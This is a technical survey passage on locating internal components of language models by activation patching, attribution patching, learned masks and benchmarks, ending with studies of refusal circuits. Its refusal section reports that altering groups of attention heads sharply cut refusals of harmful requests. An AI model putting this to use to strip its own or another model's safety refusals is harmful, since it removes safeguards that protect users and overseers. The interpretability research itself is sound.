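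A simple check is to swap the whole component as well. In the example, this would turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, which would show that the diagonal direction is misleading.

### Gate heads for introspective reports

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, swapped whole attention heads to look for a gate directly. They asked models to detect changes to their own activations. In each prompt, they listed ten numbered words and told the model that a researcher might have altered its internal state at one of them. The model had to give the number of that word or answer "none". The text was the same whether or not they had altered anything, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading it.

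Zou and colleagues altered a position by adding a vector that represented a concept. They calculated this vector by recording the model's activation on "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracting the average activation over many words. The vector they added was three to six times as long as the original activation. They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B with six sets of labels: digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order.

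On average, the models named the correct position in 54%, 44% and 66% of altered trials respectively, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten positions at random. They correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of unaltered trials.

These figures are for concepts the researchers chose because they worked well. With digits in normal order, random vectors of the same length gave accuracies of 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that the models respond to concepts rather than to any disturbance. But they didn't choose the random vectors for how well they worked. Concepts near the bottom of their shortlist also did poorly, reaching 1.7% in Qwen3-4B. The ability may therefore be limited to a minority of concepts.

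#### Selecting the gate heads

In all three models, middle-layer activations already differed between trials where the model went on to report a position and trials where it answered "none". Activations for the ten positions became clearly distinct only later, within a single layer. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for gate heads between these two points, a range of 224 heads in Qwen3-4B and 128 in each of the other models.

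They used a learned mask, an automated search that chooses a set of heads jointly, to find 32 heads whose swapped outputs would most increase position reports in unaltered runs. A separate search found 32 heads that would most reduce them in altered runs. They chose 32 because it was the smallest number they tried at which the selected heads clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers in both directions and in all three models. They selected the heads using digits in normal order and kept the same heads for the other labels.

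The selected heads make up 2.8% of all heads in Qwen3-4B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2% in Gemma-3-12B. The two searches agreed on 18 heads in Qwen3-4B, 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 in Gemma-3-12B. Random choices from the same layers would share about five heads in Qwen3-4B and eight in each of the other two models.

#### Switching reports on and off

Zou and colleagues swapped the heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model reported any position, right or wrong, averaged over the six sets of labels. Switching heads "on" means replacing their outputs with those from an altered run, and switching them "off" means using those from an unaltered run. The router heads are a separate group in a later layer.

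| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| Unaltered, gate heads on | 41.8 | 69.3 | 62.6 |
| Unaltered, router heads on | 14.1 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Altered | 62.3 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Altered, gate heads off | 18.5 | 39.3 | 19.3 |
| Altered, gate heads off, router heads on | 23.7 | 46.1 | 26.3 |

By the formulas above, the first set of gate heads has a sufficiency of 0.60 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 in Gemma-3-12B. The second set has a necessity of 0.85, 0.94 and 0.89 in the same three models, in that order. These effects are large and were in the same direction for every model and every set of labels. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B are less impressive than they look, because it reported a position in 37% of unaltered trials, which left a smaller gap to explain.

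The sufficiency and necessity scores come from different sets of heads, so they don't show that any one set is both necessary and sufficient. Swapping only the 16 to 18 shared heads in both directions would be a better test.

#### The heads that choose the position

To find the router heads, the researchers switched off one head at a time in altered runs and measured the loss of accuracy. Most heads made almost no difference. Switching off any of two heads in Qwen3-4B, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-3-12B caused the largest losses. In each model, these heads were in the layer where the ten positions became distinct.

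In another experiment, they altered one position but forced the router heads to attend to the token just after a different position. The models then reported that other position in 63%, 70% and 36% of trials, and the altered position in 2%, 4% and 28%. So in Llama-3.1-8B, redirecting one head out of 1,024 usually determined the reported position. The effect was weaker in Gemma-3-12B, which still reported the altered position more often than the other one for two of the six sets of labels.

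To separate the two roles, they started with an unaltered run, then switched on the gate heads using outputs from a run altered at one position and the router heads using outputs from a run altered at another. The models reported the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Together with the table, this is good evidence that the gate heads mainly influence whether a model reports a position, and the router heads mainly influence which one it reports. The division isn't complete, because switching off only the router heads in altered runs also lowered the rate of position reports by 6 to 14 percentage points.

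#### What the gate heads respond to

The models located some concepts much more easily than others. The easier concepts changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more, but the changes aligned better with what the heads attend to. For example, the main change in the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the easier concepts, while the resulting change in the attention score at the correct position was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large.

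Zou and colleagues then removed the five leading components of the change that these inputs caused in each gate head's output. For the easier concepts, with digits as labels, position reports fell from 50% to 7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84% to 14% in Gemma-3-12B, but only from 81% to 68% in Llama-3.1-8B. The account of how the gate heads work is therefore much less complete for Llama-3.1-8B.

These groups of heads are among the better candidates for a gate that controls one behaviour, but they may affect others too. The searches selected heads that shifted the model between "none" and a position, so the heads might influence any choice between "none" and a specific answer. One test would be to ask the model which of ten words is misspelt, with "none" as an option, and swap the same heads. If the swap also moved its answers between "none" and a word, the heads would not be specific to detecting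 changes in the model's own activations.

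## Searching a whole model: screens, approximations and controls

Zou and colleagues could limit their search to a few hundred heads because they already knew which layers mattered. Without such a clue, a search has to cover the whole model, and exact swaps soon take too much computation. Swapping each of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B on 120 pairs of inputs takes 138,240 patched runs in each direction, and swapping all 662,976 pairs of heads would take almost 80 million. There are far more neurons than heads, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

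Researchers therefore screen all the components with a score that takes little compute, then test the highest-ranked ones with exact swaps. Missed components are a more serious problem than false positives, because the exact swaps show when a highly ranked component is useless, but nobody tests an important component that the screen ranked near the bottom.

### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest screen relies on the final vector being a sum of the components' outputs. The model divides this vector by a number s to give it a standard length, then multiplies it by one vector u for each token in the vocabulary to get the logits. If o is a component's output at the last token position, its direct logit attribution for "Paris" over "Rome" is:

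attribution = (u_Paris − u_Rome) · o / s

The attributions of all the components and the starting vector add up to the difference between the two logits. One ordinary run is enough to calculate them all.

This score favours carriers because it leaves out a component's effects through later layers. In the French example, the three later heads each received 33% of the score and the gate received 1.1%. Components at earlier token positions score exactly zero, because only the vector at the last position produces the next token. In the sentence about Anna and Tom, a head that detects the repeated name at the second "Tom" therefore scores zero, however much the answer depends on it. Attribution also missed a proposed gate for refusal, which the next section discusses.

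If an exact swap shows that a component has a large total effect, a low attribution can still help identify it as a gate, because a gate should have both.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching includes the indirect routes but approximates them. Let M be the score of interest, a the component's activation in the current run, and δ the change that a swap would make to it. For a small change:

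M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ

The estimated effect of the swap is ∇M(a) · δ, the gradient of the score times the change in activation. Two forward passes, one on each input, give δ for every component. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives every gradient. For 120 pairs of inputs, this takes 360 passes instead of 138,240, and the same passes also cover the neurons.

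The approximation can fail badly for a gate. Suppose the French gate writes a number a, which is 0 on English prompts and 2 on French ones. It adds 0.025a directly to the French score. It also controls one unit, which replaces the three later heads and adds 4.5 × max(0, a − 1) to the score. The total is again 0 on an English prompt and 4.55 on a French one.

On the English prompt, the unit is off and would stay off if a were slightly larger. The gradient through the unit is therefore zero, and attribution patching counts only the direct route, 0.025 × 2 = 0.05. This is the same score that direct logit attribution gives the gate. An actual swap raises a to 2, which turns the unit on and adds 4.55.

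Starting from the French prompt helps here because the unit is already on and has a gradient. But many parts of a network also level off at the top. The second unit in the table adds nothing until a reaches 0.5, then its contribution rises linearly to 4.5 at a = 1.5 and stays there.

| Estimated effect of swapping the gate | French activation into English run | English activation into French run |
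|---|---|---|
| Exact swap, either unit | +4.55 | −4.55 |
| Attribution patching, first unit | +0.05 | −9.05 |
| Attribution patching, second unit | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gradient averaged over the whole change, either unit | +4.55 | −4.55 |

Attention resembles the second unit. If only one key changes, the share of attention its token receives follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when the share is close to 0 or 1.

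### Repairs to the gradient

The last row of the table uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations instead of taking it at one end. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that doing this separately for every head would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in an 8-billion-parameter model. A faster version moves along a straight line between the two inputs' token vectors, typically in five steps, and calculates the gradients for all components at each step. This version can still miss a gate that switches on abruptly between two steps, and the points in between do not correspond to any real text.

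Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* to fix two causes of missed components. One is saturated attention, which AtP* handles by recalculating the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 2%, the estimate is 5 − 4.998 = 0.002, which is 50 times too small. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averages the absolute values. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, AtP* generally found the most important components with much less compute than testing them in random order. However, Kramár and colleagues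 tested it on only a few pairs of prompts and two larger sets.

Neither repair would find the gate in the table. The attention repair corrects only the scores of the queries and keys, so an earlier component that feeds a levelled-off query still receives almost no gradient. The other repair sets one layer's gradient to zero, which doesn't restore a gradient that was already zero.

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the approximation:

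M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Calculating the new term takes one extra backward pass per component. The paper shows that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, and that correcting only for the curvature of the component's own activation function makes the estimates much worse.

In GPT-2 small, one layer-4 head in the indirect-object circuit ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The new term moved it up to 12th. For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps reduced the average error on the indirect-object task from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On factual recall, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

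To save time, they suggest correcting only the components for which the new term is large compared with the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, their recommended cut-off caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though it flagged 40% of all components. But in the French example, the second derivative is also zero while the unit is off, so the check would miss the error in the estimate of 0.05, although the true effect is 91 times larger. Real activation functions are smoother than this, so the second derivative would usually be small instead of exactly zero.

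Another repair, RelP, replaces the gradient with fixed rules for passing credit backwards through each type of layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared this method and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. However, one of RelP's rules treats attention proportions as constants, so a component that works by changing where later heads attend gets no credit for doing so. The S-inhibition heads work this way. RelP therefore seems much better suited to finding carriers than to finding this kind of gate.

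### Learned masks

A learned mask gives each component a multiplier between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact). Training adjusts all the multipliers together while the model's weights stay fixed, so components don't have to be scored one at a time. Zou and colleagues used a mask to choose their 32 heads.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, apply this to every attention head at once. They call the multipliers gates, but a multiplier is a tool for measuring a head and doesn't imply that the head is a gate in the sense used here. If G is the set of multipliers, they minimise:

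−Σ log P(correct text | G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first term is the model's ordinary prediction error on the task. In the second, σ⁻¹ is a function that increases with the multiplier, so a positive λ pushes the multipliers towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. The researchers limit this push so that it matters mainly for heads that have little effect on the error. They first fit the mask with λ = 0, then use the result as the starting point for one fit in each direction. Comparing the two fits gives three classes of head:

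| Class | Multiplier when pushed towards 1 | Multiplier when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Task performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Task performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each fit from ten random starts. When they removed heads in order of their scores, performance changed in the expected direction for each class. On average, about a quarter of heads were facilitating for syntax and common-sense questions, and about half for mathematics. But the heads identified as facilitating varied greatly between runs. The table gives the range across the four models.

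| Task | Heads facilitating in every run | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7% to 1.5% | 68% to 73% |
| Common sense | 3.0% to 18.7% | 57% to 75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% to 38.3% | 74% to 81% |

Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. If two heads back each other up, one run can keep the first and another run the second. A head without a backup should be facilitating in every run, so the middle column is the better place to look for a single point of failure. For syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, that column contains about 14 of the 1,024 heads.

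Those 14 heads could still be support components, because the formula measures error on only one task. Setting a head's multiplier to 0 is also zero ablation, which can exaggerate the head's importance.

A second version of the method tests specificity more directly. Nam and colleagues fitted a mask to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that had to ruin performance when the prompt gave ten examples of a task, but preserve it when the prompt gave an instruction and one example. They fitted the mask on five simple word tasks and tested it on a sixth, then repeated this with the formats swapped. When the test task was making nouns plural, the mask for disabling instructions reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with ten examples fell only to 92%. The opposite mask was less selective, reducing accuracy with ten examples from 98% to 0% but also reducing accuracy with instructions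 to 21%. The masks preserved performance with examples in four of the six tasks and with instructions in three.

### How well the methods recover known circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing search methods on four types of task: finding the indirect object, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and science questions. Most of the methods score edges. An edge is one component's contribution to the input of one later component.

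The benchmark keeps a method's highest-scoring edges and replaces the activity on all the others with values from a matched input. For circuits of several sizes, it then measures what fraction of the original logit difference remains. A method's distance is the average gap between this fraction and 1, so a lower distance is better.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use an indirect-object circuit they had designed, so they knew which edges a method should find. The second column gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge from this circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5.

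| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, indirect object, GPT-2 small | Distance, indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Distance, hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
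| Integrated gradients, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients along the path between inputs did best on average across the full benchmark. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many together. Only one model has a known circuit, so the second column is weak evidence about which method is best in general.

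Whole components score poorly partly because the benchmark's rules count all of a component's outgoing edges as part of it. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how best to search for a single head. Its tasks also test how a model chooses an answer, not whether it starts a behaviour such as refusing.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered the circuit-finding track. Averaging the scores of several methods worked well, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. However, discarding these edges did much worse than the standard methods on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B (a distance of 0.45, against 0.14 for integrated gradients between inputs).

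A method can score highly without having found the only circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a search called ACDC 75 times on a copying task in five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. ACDC tests edges one by one and removes those the behaviour survives without. It returned different circuits for common and rare words, and also when repeated on words of similar frequency. But the circuits were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

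A lenient test can also greatly exaggerate success. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. This has raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to check one method's circuit against another's. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software library that includes several kinds of search so that users can do this. The methods can disagree. Li and Subramani found a mean correlation of only 0.36 between the component scores that RelP and integrated gradients gave on the same prompt.

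### Controls for a claim

Researchers need to compare any candidate a search finds with random components from the same layers. Damage to an early layer passes through more of the network than damage to a late one, so a difference in layer alone can change the size of the effect. Li and Subramani matched their random components for number and type but not for layer, even though their circuits were mostly in later layers.

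A large search also produces false positives. If 1,152 heads had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 58 of them. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.004% for single heads and 0.000008% for pairs. These thresholds are hard to reach with random controls, because a larger effect than all of 100 random sets is significant only at about the 1% level. Choosing a shortlist on one set of inputs and testing it on another is more practical. For a shortlist of 20 heads, the threshold is then 0.25%, which is reachable with 399 random sets.

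The new inputs should differ in more than their exact wording. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the private indirect-object test uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A second measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of the correct answer, helps detect swaps that raise the logit difference only by damaging the model.

General ability needs a separate test, on ordinary text and unrelated tasks. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) makes this test part of the search. It uses gradients to propose a small set of changes, then runs the real model and accepts the changes only if they are small, move the target behaviour far enough and have little effect on other outputs. It also recommends varying the strength of a change and reversing its sign, which for a gate can reveal a threshold that a single on-or-off test would miss.

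Researchers should also read a sample of the outputs, because a program that detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" would count a page of backslashes as evidence that refusal had been removed.

A test may show no change only because it included too few trials. Suppose removing an attention head changes none of 30 answers. If the removal really changed 10% of answers, the chance of seeing no change in 30 trials would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it changed 5%, the chance would be 21%. By the usual 95% standard, 30 trials without a change therefore rule out only rates above about 10%. To rule out rates above 1%, researchers need 299 trials without a change. These should use different prompts, because 299 answers to the same prompt provide little evidence about the effect on other prompts.

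### An ordered search

These methods are most useful in combination, because they miss different things. The costs below are for attention heads in Qwen3-4B.

1. **Define the behaviour and choose matched inputs.** Set some inputs aside for the final test. The search will miss any component that behaves the same way on both inputs of every pair.
2. **Look for support components.** The one-prompt search for super weights is quick, and it identifies parts that would break the whole model. It misses support components that don't produce spikes.
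3. **Screen every head.** Use integrated gradients in both directions and a second method that works differently. This can miss gates that switch on abruptly, effects that cancel out, and heads that matter on only a few prompts.
4. **Check what the screen rejected.** Swapping all the heads in each of the 36 layers together takes 8,640 runs for 120 input pairs in both directions. Kramár and colleagues also swap random subsets of the rejected components to estimate the largest effect that the screen could have missed. Both checks can miss heads whose effects cancel, and the estimate assumes that effects roughly add up, which is not true of backups.
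5. **Swap the shortlisted heads exactly, in both directions.** For 50 heads, this takes 12,000 runs. A gate with a backup should still pass the sufficiency test, but heads that work only in combination can fail it.
6. **Test combinations.** The 50 heads form 1,225 pairs, which take 24,500 runs in one direction on 20 input pairs. Learned masks from several random starts can find larger groups. Pairwise tests miss groups of three or more, and a mask may settle on one group and miss another that works equally well.
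7. **Separate gates from carriers.** Compare each head's total effect with its direct logit attribution, then use path patching to see which later components respond. This can miss a gate that acts through many weak routes.
8. **Run the final test on the inputs set aside in step 1.** Fix the heads and the measures beforehand, and apply all the controls. Even a clear result can miss a backup that becomes active only on a kind of input that nobody tried.

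## Refusal as a test case: where the kinds of evidence disagree

Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far on refusal, which is when a model declines a dangerous or forbidden request. The results can look contradictory. By one measure, refusal depends on a single direction in activation space. By another, it involves between 28% and 48% of the blocks in the first part of the network, depending on the model. When one researcher altered his best candidate for a single gate, the model refused almost as often as before.

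### Why researchers study refusal

One reason is that refusal is easy to score. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts speech as well as text. All 300 of the model's refusals opened with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". Researchers can therefore compare the logits z of typical refusal openers, such as "I" and "Sorry", with those of typical compliant openers, such as "Sure" and "Here":

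G = log Σ e^z (refusal openers) − log Σ e^z (compliant openers)

G is the log odds that the answer starts with a refusal opener rather than a compliant one. At G = 0 the two are equally likely, and at G = 6 a refusal opener is about 400 times as likely. Calculating G takes a single forward pass and doesn't require the model to write an answer.

The other reason is that refusal seems to depend on only a few internal signals. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues linked refusal in a range of chat models to a single direction in the residual stream. But in 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that influence refusal, and Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

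*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refused prompt, including requests for help with a crime and questions that leave out necessary information. For each kind, it lists 3,000 internal features linked to refusal. Any two lists share between 2,285 and 2,878 features, so the features linked to different kinds of refusal overlap heavily but not completely.

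Many components can write to the same direction, so refusal could depend on one direction even if no single head mattered much. A researcher looking for a gate has to find out which components write the refusal signal and whether one of them activates the others.

### A candidate gate in Qwen3-8B

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for a component that turns the recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal. He tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 120 pairs of questions. One question in each pair was about a politically sensitive topic in China, and the other was a similar question about somewhere else. For example, one question was about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the other was about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

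His candidate is head 17 in layer 17, or L17.H17. It ranked 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution, which counts only a head's direct effect on the output. Under four related definitions of the score, it ranked between 277th and 314th. The highest-ranked heads were near the end of the network, where one would expect to find carriers.

Frank used a second screen, which altered one head at a time, to choose ten heads for activation patching. To score the patching, he took the start of the model's answer to the control question and measured how much less likely the model was to produce the same words after the sensitive question. Necessity and sufficiency are shares of this gap, so neither measures the rate of refusal.

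L17.H17 had the strongest joint result of the ten, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. Both effects are very small compared with those of the gate in the French example, which scored 100% on both measures. If effects added up, it would take about 88 heads as necessary as L17.H17 to reach 100% necessity.

The effect is probably real. Frank flipped the signs of the measured effects at random 10,000 times, and none of the random results was as strong, even when he allowed for having picked the best of ten heads. But this test doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

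The score also reflects the topic as well as refusal. Even a model willing to discuss both topics would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with the opening of an answer about the Berlin Wall. A head that carried only information about the topic could therefore pass both tests. But if most of the gap comes from the topic, 1.13% understates the head's share of the part that concerns refusal.

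Refusals were also rare on these questions. An automated check counted only 9 in Qwen3-8B's 120 answers, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. The model usually gave a factual, evasive or slanted answer instead, and such answers are hard to score. In another run with 120 political questions, an automated check again counted 9 refusals, but two human raters working separately counted 22 and 44.

### The effect on later heads

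If L17.H17 is a gate, removing it should weaken the later heads that depend on it. Frank set its output to zero and measured the direct contributions of six later heads. Five fell by between 5% and 26%, and the sixth rose, offsetting about 30% of their combined loss.

He then ran a smaller control on 20 pairs of questions. Removing L17.H17 suppressed the later heads by 10.51% on average, while removing each of ten random heads at similar depths suppressed them by 3.91% on average and 7.66% at most. This is fair evidence that the later heads depend on L17.H17 more than on most heads at similar depths. It isn't conclusive, because a head with no special role would have a larger effect than all ten random heads about 9% of the time.

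The dependence is also partial. In the French example, the three later heads contributed nothing once the gate was removed, whereas here the later heads kept about nine-tenths of their contribution. Some of the signal probably goes through feed-forward blocks. By a different internal score, the leading feed-forward blocks in Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for L17.H17. A higher score isn't surprising, because a whole block is much larger than a head, but the result does suggest that some of the signal can bypass the head.

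### Results in other models

Frank ran the same series of tests on two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the candidate head | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Necessity by patching | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Later heads weakened by its removal | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

In Phi-4-mini, the three weakened heads lost between 6% and 16% of their contributions. A fourth hardly changed, and the fifth became slightly stronger.

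An earlier version of the paper counted three of five heads in Gemma-2-2B as weakened after the candidate head was removed. Two of the five come before the candidate, so removing it can't affect what they compute. One of these two still appeared to weaken, apparently because removing a head changes the final normalisation step, which rescales every component's contribution. The current version leaves both out. The same problem could affect any study that measures contributions after removing a component.

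The evidence from nine more models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, is much weaker. Frank screened them for candidates but didn't test whether later heads depended on those candidates. The candidates' necessity ranged from 1.0% to 4.7%. For each model, he picked the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, so a head could be picked without passing both tests. The head he reports for Llama-3.3-70B came from a different screen. It had a necessity of 2.0% but a slightly negative sufficiency, so he doesn't consider it a trigger. The choice of head also depended on the sample. In one Llama model, the leading candidate was in layer 13 with 16 pairs of prompts and in layer 27 with 120.

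### What the models wrote

None of these measures shows whether a model would stop refusing. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini by altering different groups of heads and giving the model harmful requests. Two human raters, who didn't know which heads he had altered, scored 33 responses for each condition. They agreed on 194 of the 198 responses, and a third rater settled the rest.

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
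|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | n/a |
| The candidate gate | 32 | −3.0 (−15.3 to +7.7) |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Ten heads across layers | 8 | −75.8 (−87.2 to −56.0) |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 | −57.6 (−72.8 to −37.8) |

If Phi-4-mini refuses no harmless requests, the candidate gate has a necessity of 0.03 for actual refusals, and the ten heads together have a necessity of 0.76. Because the sample is small, altering the gate alone could still reduce refusals by as much as 15 points. But these results rule out the simplest explanation, that the model stops refusing whenever that one head is disturbed.

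The large effect of altering ten heads doesn't necessarily mean that they back each other up. Suppose G is 6 and altering any one head lowers it by 1. With one head altered, G is 5 and a refusal opener is still about 150 times as likely as a compliant one, so the response hardly ever changes. Altering ten such heads lowers G to −4, and the model almost always complies. A behaviour with a threshold can therefore withstand the loss of any one part but fail when it loses several, even if the parts work independently.

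The experiment's six conditions also didn't include a control that altered ten random heads from the same layers, so part of the effect could come from disturbing that many heads at once. The raters judged only whether each response was a refusal, so their ratings don't distinguish a useful answer from a garbled one.

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the candidate had the highest necessity of the twelve models, but altering whole groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, by an automated count. A component's effect on later heads therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the model's responses.

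Frank also checked whether an internal measure of the refusal signal predicted individual responses in Phi-4-mini. Across all conditions, its correlation with refusal was 0.43, but this mostly reflected differences between conditions. Within the same condition, the correlation was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. This second figure is uncertain because almost every response was a refusal in three of the five conditions.

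A separate study, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), also found that single heads had little effect on actual decisions. The study swapped one head at a time between prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered. The most effective heads changed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The second result is weak evidence, because 0 out of 10 rules out only rates above about 26%. Intervening on the whole residual stream at one late layer had a much larger effect, reducing refusals of harmless requests from 55% to about 18%.

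### How Frank's claims changed

Earlier versions of *How Alignment Routes* made stronger claims, and the paper's page at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still shows an earlier abstract.

| Subject | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| L17.H17 | A gate that is "causally necessary" | The strongest trigger candidate of the ten heads tested |
| The other nine models | The same pattern as in the first three | Screening results only |
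| How to audit a large model | Patching is the only reliable method | Combine tests of behaviour with several kinds of intervention |
| Effect on responses | Based on automated judges | Human scores for Phi-4-mini, and a negative result for Gemma-2-2B |

The interpretation and the human scores changed most between versions, while the measurements on Qwen3-8B stayed nearly the same. The current version describes L17.H17 as a trigger within a distributed process, not a self-contained refusal mechanism. The earlier version's main text already said that the circuit was "not a single point of failure but a distributed trigger", so its abstract gave a simpler impression than its results.

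The claim about auditing had the weakest support. Frank had compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The effect of what he then called ablation was 58 times weaker in the larger model, while necessity by patching fell only from 2.4% to 1.3%. But the current version explains that the intervention subtracted five times a head's signal along the tested direction, which reversed the signal and made it four times as large, so it wasn't true ablation. Also, nobody knows which heads control refusal in the 72-billion-parameter model, so neither method could be checked against a known answer.

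The current version also withdraws an argument that later heads amplify L17.H17's signal. The argument was based on the head's rank, which was second among heads up to its own layer but outside the top 20 by the end of the network. A head's rank can fall because more heads enter the ranking, even if its own contribution stays the same. The case for a trigger therefore rests on the patching and removal results.

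### From detection to refusal

Chu, Sun and Weng (September 2026) tested a similar idea in *From Detection to Refusal*, using groups of heads instead of single ones. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. They called the heads that attended more to the harmful word "detection heads", and the heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction during the response "refusal heads".

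To test whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads, they swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts and measured how much the refusal heads' contribution changed. The table gives the results as necessity and sufficiency. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they doubled the detection heads' outputs. It shows the percentage of safe answers to adversarial prompts before and after the doubling, as judged by an automated classifier.

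| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Safe answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 72%, 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 55%, 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 40%, 79% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 6%, 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 27%, 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 53%, 91% |

In five of the six models, the detection heads account for a substantial part of the refusal heads' activity. These effects are much larger than the 1.13% for L17.H17, but they are for a group of heads, and the score measures only the refusal heads. Sufficiency is higher than necessity in every model, which suggests that the detection heads have partial backups.

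In Llama-3-8B, unlike the other models, swapping the outputs of the detection heads barely changed the refusal heads. Yet doubling those outputs raised the rate of safe answers by 25 points, close to the maximum possible. In Guanaco-7B, the swaps had a clear effect on the refusal heads, but doubling added only 2 points. Strengthening a component and replacing its activation are different tests, so both results can be right, but the internal score was a poor guide to how the answers would change.

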